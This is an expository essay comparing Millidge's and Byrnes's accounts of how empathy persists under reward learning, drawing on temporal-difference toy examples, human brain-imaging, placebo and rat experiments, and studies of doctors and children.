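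In Millidge's account, the cortex builds a detailed model of the world with a vast number of possible states, while innate circuits supply only a simple signal of how good or bad things are. The brain therefore has to learn a predictor of this signal that generalises across states. Millidge calls this predictor a reward model, but it does the same job as the value estimates in the cookie example. A good world model represents a stubbed toe in much the same way whoever stubs it. The predictor has learned that one's own stubbed toe is bad, so it also gives a low value to a friend's.

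A brain could avoid the overlap by storing every concept twice, once for itself and once for other people. Millidge points out that this would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.

Millidge separates caring about people from understanding them. Any agent with a good enough world model will infer what others think and feel, because this helps it predict what they do, and a ruthless agent could use that knowledge to exploit them. Caring also requires the agent's learned values to generalise to other people. Millidge thinks this happens in two predictors. One estimates reward and motivates people to help. The other, centred on the amygdala, predicts bodily reactions and makes people wince at someone else's injury.

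If Millidge is right, empathy should be stronger the more others resemble us. He cites evidence that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to humans. He also suggests that more powerful learners might have wider empathy, although he adds that they might draw finer distinctions. A learner needs finer distinctions to correct the generalisation error.

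### Tofu and feta

Byrnes raised this problem in a comment on Millidge's essay, using chocolate instead of cookies as the example. He argued that, since adults still have empathy, something must explain why the errors do not remove it.

*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) illustrates the argument with tofu and feta. A child who loves tofu might expect to like feta, because the two look alike and people eat both with a fork. That expectation stops mattering once the child tastes feta, or even earlier if someone explains that it is a different food, so an adult's liking for feta doesn't depend on liking tofu.

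Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with his friend Ahmed eating it. Both events involve tofu, but Byrnes only needs to chew and only gets full when he is the one eating. His brain must represent these differences to make sense of events, so the value predictor can use them too. He accepts that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, and that the concepts continue to overlap, so that thinking about Ahmed's happiness uses some of the same neurons as being happy. But he denies that this overlap stops the value predictor from learning separate values for the two.

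The argument that concern for others should be trained away is strong because all four conditions for correction seem to hold. People constantly see others eat, they get no reward when it happens, they can tell themselves apart from Ahmed, and they can still learn. Assigning "someone else is eating" to a separate latent cause would not preserve the concern either. The learner would keep its old value for eating, but the new cause would have a value of zero. Millidge himself agreed with commenters that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect.

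### Slow correction and tolerated errors

Millidge's first answer to Byrnes was that people generally do lose much of their empathy with age and experience, and get used to both distressing and delightful sights. On this view, the update rule needs no change.

Byrnes agreed that he might stop wincing if he saw someone punched in the stomach every day. But he suspected that he would mostly be learning to direct his attention elsewhere, because wincing is unpleasant. Millidge replied that avoidance cannot explain a loss of shared pleasure, because people would want to seek that pleasure out.

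Wincing may also be slow to fade for a good reason. Byrnes gives the example of a flash in the corner of the eye that precedes a blow 2 per cent of the time. Tensing the stomach takes so little effort that it makes sense to do it every time, so the brain should learn much less from a false alarm than from a blow. If each false alarm lowered the prediction by 0.5 per cent, it would take about 140 false alarms to halve it, and someone who sees one real punch a year would keep wincing all their life.

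This helps explain a reflex, but it is less convincing for the values that guide choices. One commenter on Millidge's essay accepted that a harmless flinch might survive, but expected learning to remove anything that made an animal change its plans. Byrnes guesses that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe. The brain should therefore be able to learn that two similar situations have different values.

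Marc Carauleanu, who has defended a view similar to Millidge's, suggested that the brain might tolerate errors of empathy when little is at stake. He was unsure of this and had no model of how it would work. Perhaps errors below some threshold do not change the value estimate. With a threshold of 1 and a learning rate of 0.25, V(Joe) would fall from 2 to 0.84 in three steps and stay there.

A threshold below which the brain leaves errors uncorrected can preserve only weak concern, because larger errors would still be corrected. To preserve the concern that makes people give up a great deal for others, the threshold would have to be so high that many other serious errors would also go uncorrected. It would also have to apply only to empathy, or a mistaken liking for feta would last too.

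### When other people's welfare pays

A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* proposed that concern for others might persist without any special circuit, because other people's welfare often predicts one's own. For example, a child whose parents are doing well is more likely to get fed.

In the temporal-difference rule, Joe's sharing raises the value of what comes next. Suppose that one in every five times Joe gets a cookie, he then gives the learner a cookie worth 10. The expected reward a step later is 2, so with a discount factor of 0.9, V(Joe) settles at 1.8 instead of zero. The learner has no error to correct, because Joe getting a cookie really does lead to reward.

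Byrnes objected that such concern should vanish when it no longer benefits the person who feels it. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for not caring about their parents' welfare even while they depend on them. He also did not see why kindness to parents should spread to everyone, since children who call their parents "mom and dad" do not use those names for anyone else.

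The commenter answered that kindness still brings rewards in almost every setting, so people are right to keep expecting them. He added that many psychopaths learned their antisocial behaviour in abusive homes, where kindness brought them nothing.

This is a plausible explanation for kindness among colleagues and neighbours. It explains less well why people care about those who can never repay them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he would refuse to vaporise a distant planet of peaceful aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever find out. One commenter thought that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep accepting such offers, and that the risk of getting caught matters more to human behaviour than Byrnes suggests. Byrnes agreed, because he uses human kindness to show that such concern is possible, not that it is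 universal.

The commenter's theory could still explain some unrewarded kindness as a further generalisation error. If kindness is nearly always rewarded, people may encounter too few exceptions to learn when it isn't.

### A real reward for someone else's feelings

Millidge's main explanation is that the brain turns the spillover into an actual reward or punishment. He suggests that the signal passes to another region, which produces reward if the signal concerns a friend and punishment if it concerns an enemy, so spillover can lead to either sympathy or spite. If Joe is a friend and his cookie brings the learner a reward of 2, then δ = 2 − 2 = 0, and V(Joe) stays at 2. If Joe is an enemy and his pleasure brings −2, the learner comes to dislike seeing him eat.

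Byrnes wanted to know how that region could tell a friend from an enemy, and what exactly the raw signal was. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, offers his own answer, a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem:

1. Innate detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person".
2. This signal briefly draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling now active in the cortex probably belongs to the idea of the other person.
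3. A predictor that has learned which feelings go with one's own pleasure or displeasure responds to that feeling.
4. The circuit converts the result into reward, with the sign depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy.

Bodily arousal sets the size of the reward. Byrnes feels friendly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because those encounters matter more to him. In simplified form:

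r = importance × friendship × apparent pleasure

Friendship is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person seems to be suffering.

The predictor in step 3 learns from a person's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. This is the spillover Millidge describes, and it persists because the predictor learns only while people are attending to their own bodies. The two theories are therefore closer than the dispute over tofu suggests. Both start from an overlap between self and other, and both need evolved mechanisms to preserve it.

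Byrnes is fairly confident about the detectors and predictors, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". In a May 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he still describes the theory as a sketch.

### Caring about people who are absent

A reward that depended on seeing a face could not make anyone care about a friend in another city. Byrnes therefore adds a person-detector that learns to recognise thoughts of a friend as thoughts about a person. The detector can then trigger the same signal as seeing a face, much like the predictors that trigger the reactions they predict.

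This creates another correction problem. When Joe is away, no face or voice confirms that a person is there, so the detector seems to have made a mistake. Suppose the detector responds to the thought of Joe with a strength of 1 and has a learning rate of 0.25. If it learned from his absence, ten thoughts about him would reduce the response to 0.06, and the sympathy that depends on it would nearly disappear.

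Byrnes proposes that the learned detector has a learning rate of zero unless the innate detectors sense a person. It learns what people are like only when they are present, so its responses at other times are not trained away. The thought of Joe's misfortune therefore continues to bring a real negative reward.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses a hidden spider to explain why generalisation has to happen before the reward. An innate circuit can detect a spider in plain view, but not one that a person only knows is nearby. Suppose the circuit punishes only the sight of a spider, and the fear of hidden spiders comes from a generalised value estimate. Someone could then close their eyes, receive no punishment and gradually stop fearing hidden spiders. But if the system that issues the punishment also generalises, the thought of a hidden spider is itself unpleasant, and the value estimate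 stays accurate.

This kind of sympathy gives people a reason to escape from it. They can look away from a suffering friend, decide that the friend is doing fine, or come to see the friend as unimportant, an enemy or less than a person. Byrnes connects this with compassion fatigue, and finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention. He suggests they do partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, and partly because anxiety holds their attention. Love may also play a part.

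The explanations differ over whom people should care about least.

| Explanation | Change to the learning rule | Concern should be weakest for |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover alone | None | People whose lives one watches most |
| Tolerated errors | Small errors do not count | No one in particular, but it should be weak for all |
| Shared interests | The next value is above zero because the other person may help | People who cannot help |
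| Innate social reward | The reward itself depends on others' feelings | Enemies, and friends who are out of sight |
| Social reward with a protected person-detector | In addition, the detector's learning rate is zero when nobody is present | Enemies, and anyone who does not seem like a person |

### Friends and strangers

In the cookie example, V(Joe) fell to zero while a stranger's cookie kept a value of 1.33. Spillover alone therefore predicts that people will feel more for a stranger than for a friend, because they have had more chances to learn that the friend's pleasure brings them nothing. Ordinary experience suggests the opposite, and brain scans give this some support.

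Mobbs and colleagues helped start this line of research in 2009. *The anatomy of empathy* describes their experiment, in which people watched videos of two game-show contestants talking about their political and social views. Only one contestant gave answers that most people would approve of. The viewers then watched both contestants play a card-guessing game from inside a scanner, so the researchers could compare responses to a likeable and an unlikeable player.

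*Empathic responses to unknown others are modulated by shared behavioural traits* (2020) examined similarity more directly. Its 24 participants reported how rewarding they found the successes of two players they did not know. The more a participant's behaviour resembled one player's rather than the other's, the more they favoured that player's successes (r = 0.61). The correlation was still 0.53 after controlling for how much participants liked each player. Millidge's theory predicts an effect of similarity, and liking does not seem to fully explain this one. But with so few participants, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

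If the brain turns a friend's good fortune into real reward, the ventral striatum should respond to it. *I am happy for us* describes Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki's meta-analysis of 25 studies, in which this region responded to people's own rewards but not to other people's. This seems to be evidence against an innate social reward, but the recipients ranged from strangers to relatives, so the average could hide a response that occurs only when the recipient is someone close to the observer.

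*Win for your kin* (2018) found that mothers' nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was about as active when they won something for a friend or their adolescent child as when they won for themselves. The mothers said they enjoyed winning for the others more than winning for themselves. They must have seen their children receive thousands of treats that they did not share, so if this response had only generalised from their own rewards, and nothing protected it from correction, it should have disappeared long ago.

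The result is consistent with an innate social reward, but also with shared interests, since a happy teenager makes life easier for a parent. The mothers were also the ones who won, so their brains might have been responding partly to their own success.

Activity in the ventral striatum does not simply track reward. *Neural correlates of vicarious reward processing and peer victimization experiences* (2024) scanned 62 children as they saw wins and losses for themselves, for a child who had included them and for one who had excluded them. The difference in activity between wins and losses depended on which child the outcome was for. But the ventral striatum was more active overall on the other children's trials than on the participants' own.

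### One's own pain and other people's

Researchers can use painkillers to test whether adults still use their own pain system to respond to others. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation suggest that empathy for pain* (2015), Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues used a placebo to reduce people's pain. The placebo also reduced their empathy for someone else's pain, along with activity in brain areas related to empathy. A drug that blocks the brain's opioid system stopped the placebo from reducing empathy. In 2016, Mischkowski and colleagues reported that paracetamol, a real painkiller, also reduced empathy for pain.

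A fake painkiller reduces people's concern for others' pain as well as their own pain. If people had learned entirely separate values for the two, as they do for tofu and feta, it should not affect both. The overlap therefore seems to last into adulthood and to influence how people feel. Millidge expects this, but Byrnes's circuit would produce the same result, because it estimates others' feelings with a predictor trained on one's own. Shared interests alone explain the result less well, because a person who cares about a friend only for the help they may give later has no obvious reason to care less after taking a placebo.

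It is less clear how far the overlap extends. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a sensory region, while people looked at pictures of others in pain, but the participants had been selected because they responded to placebos. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reports no reduction specific to bodily sensation when people saw realistic images. People may share the unpleasantness of someone's pain more than its physical feel.

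Placebos also work partly through expectation, so people who believe a treatment has numbed them may expect to be less moved by others' pain. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, say that the mechanism behind the placebo results is still unclear. They studied the opioid-blocking drug itself and, according to their title, found shared effects on both kinds of pain.

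Millidge's theory also predicts that people who learn poorly from their own rewards and punishments will have less empathy. He points out that psychopathy often involves a lack of empathy, difficulty learning from punishment, and an underactive or abnormal amygdala. Byrnes's theory would predict something similar, because his circuit also depends on what people have learned from their own feelings.

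### Rats that avoid hurting a neighbour

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, tested whether rats would change their behaviour to avoid harming another rat. Each rat could press either of two levers for the same amount of food. The experimenters then made each rat's preferred lever also deliver an electric shock to the feet of a rat next door. On average, the rats began to use that lever less, although individuals varied. The food had not changed, so the neighbour's shock must have lowered the value of pressing the lever.

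Both male and female rats did this, for strangers as well as cage-mates. Spillover alone does not explain this well, because repeated experience should have taught the rats that a cage-mate's pain does not hurt them. Shared interests are not a good explanation either, since a rat has no history of favours from a stranger.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues report that the effect was stronger in rats that had felt shocks themselves. This fits any theory in which the response to another's pain builds on the response to one's own. According to *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025), the effect disappeared when the rats had to choose between three pellets with a shock for the neighbour and one pellet without, so the shock seems to have mattered less to them than two extra pellets.

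*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* also reports that rats became less averse to harming their neighbour when a drug switched off their anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked in people to empathy for pain. The rats could still adapt their behaviour, so the drug had not simply left them stuck in a habit.

In a later version by Hess and colleagues, one lever gave food and shocked the other rat, while the second lever did nothing, so avoiding harm meant getting no food. Females tended to give more shocks than males, which no one had expected from the original experiment.

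None of this proves that the rats knew what their neighbour felt. A shocked rat may squeak, and other rats might find the sound innately unpleasant. Byrnes makes the same point about experiments in which rats help each other, where a happy squeak might be rewarding in itself. Even so, an innately unpleasant squeak would be a real punishment, so learning would not remove the rats' aversion to causing it.

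The rats' avoidance of the lever in this experiment could also reflect a value estimate that learning has not yet corrected. Through bootstrapping, a negative estimate for "neighbour in pain" would lower the lever's value even if the neighbour's pain were not itself punishing to the rat. Running the task for many more sessions would help to distinguish these explanations. The rats should return to their favourite lever as an uncorrected estimate fades, but they should keep avoiding it if the neighbour's pain is itself punishing.

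### What years of exposure do

Doctors see far more pain than most people, so they are a good group in which to look for fading concern. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* (2013) describes a brain-imaging study by Cheng and colleagues in which doctors and non-doctors watched short videos of hands and feet being pricked by a needle or touched with a cotton bud. In the non-doctors, the needle videos activated regions that also respond to a person's own pain, but in the doctors they activated regions involved in attention and self-control instead.

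Decety and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2010 with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* reports that people outside medicine showed an early response (N110) and a later one (P3) to the painful images, while the doctors showed neither.

This could be the fading that Millidge describes, in which the response gradually disappears after years of unrewarded predictions. The activity in self-control regions in the imaging study suggests suppression more than fading, as Byrnes suspected. *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns* also favours regulation, and infers that it must begin very early. However, the early signal would also be missing if the response had disappeared.

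A study of teenagers from both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict shows suppression more clearly. As Millidge describes it, the teenagers at first responded to pain on both sides. Their response to the other side's pain then fell, while their response to their own side's pain rose. The early response to the other side had survived, even though they had grown up being encouraged to ignore it.

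Doctors may also see a needle differently because they know that an injection usually helps the patient, so a weak response to one does not necessarily mean that they care less about suffering. And because these studies compared doctors with other people at a single point in time, the doctors may have differed before they treated any patients.

*Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* (2021) compared medical students at different stages. More senior students gave lower ratings to the pain in people's faces, largely because the newest students gave unusually high ratings. The experienced students rated pain about the same as people with no medical training, so training may have removed a beginner's extra vigilance rather than ordinary concern. However, brain scans showed that activity in two regions associated with empathy followed the pain ratings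 less closely in the experienced students than in people without medical training.

### Early childhood and a test of the person-detector

The explanations also predict different patterns of development. If concern were only spillover, it should be strongest in infancy and then decline, starting with concern for the people the child sees most. If it came from shared interests, it should grow as the child learns who provides food and comfort. An innate social reward could produce concern early and maintain it.

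An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which infants' pupils became smaller both when they helped someone and when they watched another person help. The article interprets this as a sign that the relief of suffering is rewarding in itself, whoever provides it. The result counts against the idea that infants care only about doing the helping. However, the article treats pupil size as a measure of attention, so the infants may have lost interest once the problem was over. Measurements at one age also cannot show whether concern rises or falls with experience.

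None of these experiments changed whether anyone was physically present while people learned, so none of them tests Byrnes's protected detector directly. A direct test could have volunteers get to know a stranger in person, then spend several sessions alone, thinking about good and bad things happening to that stranger. Their sympathy should weaken from one session to the next if the person-detector learns from absence, and hold up if Byrnes is right. The researchers would also have to check that the volunteers were still picturing the stranger, because sympathy would fade under either theory if they began thinking about something else.
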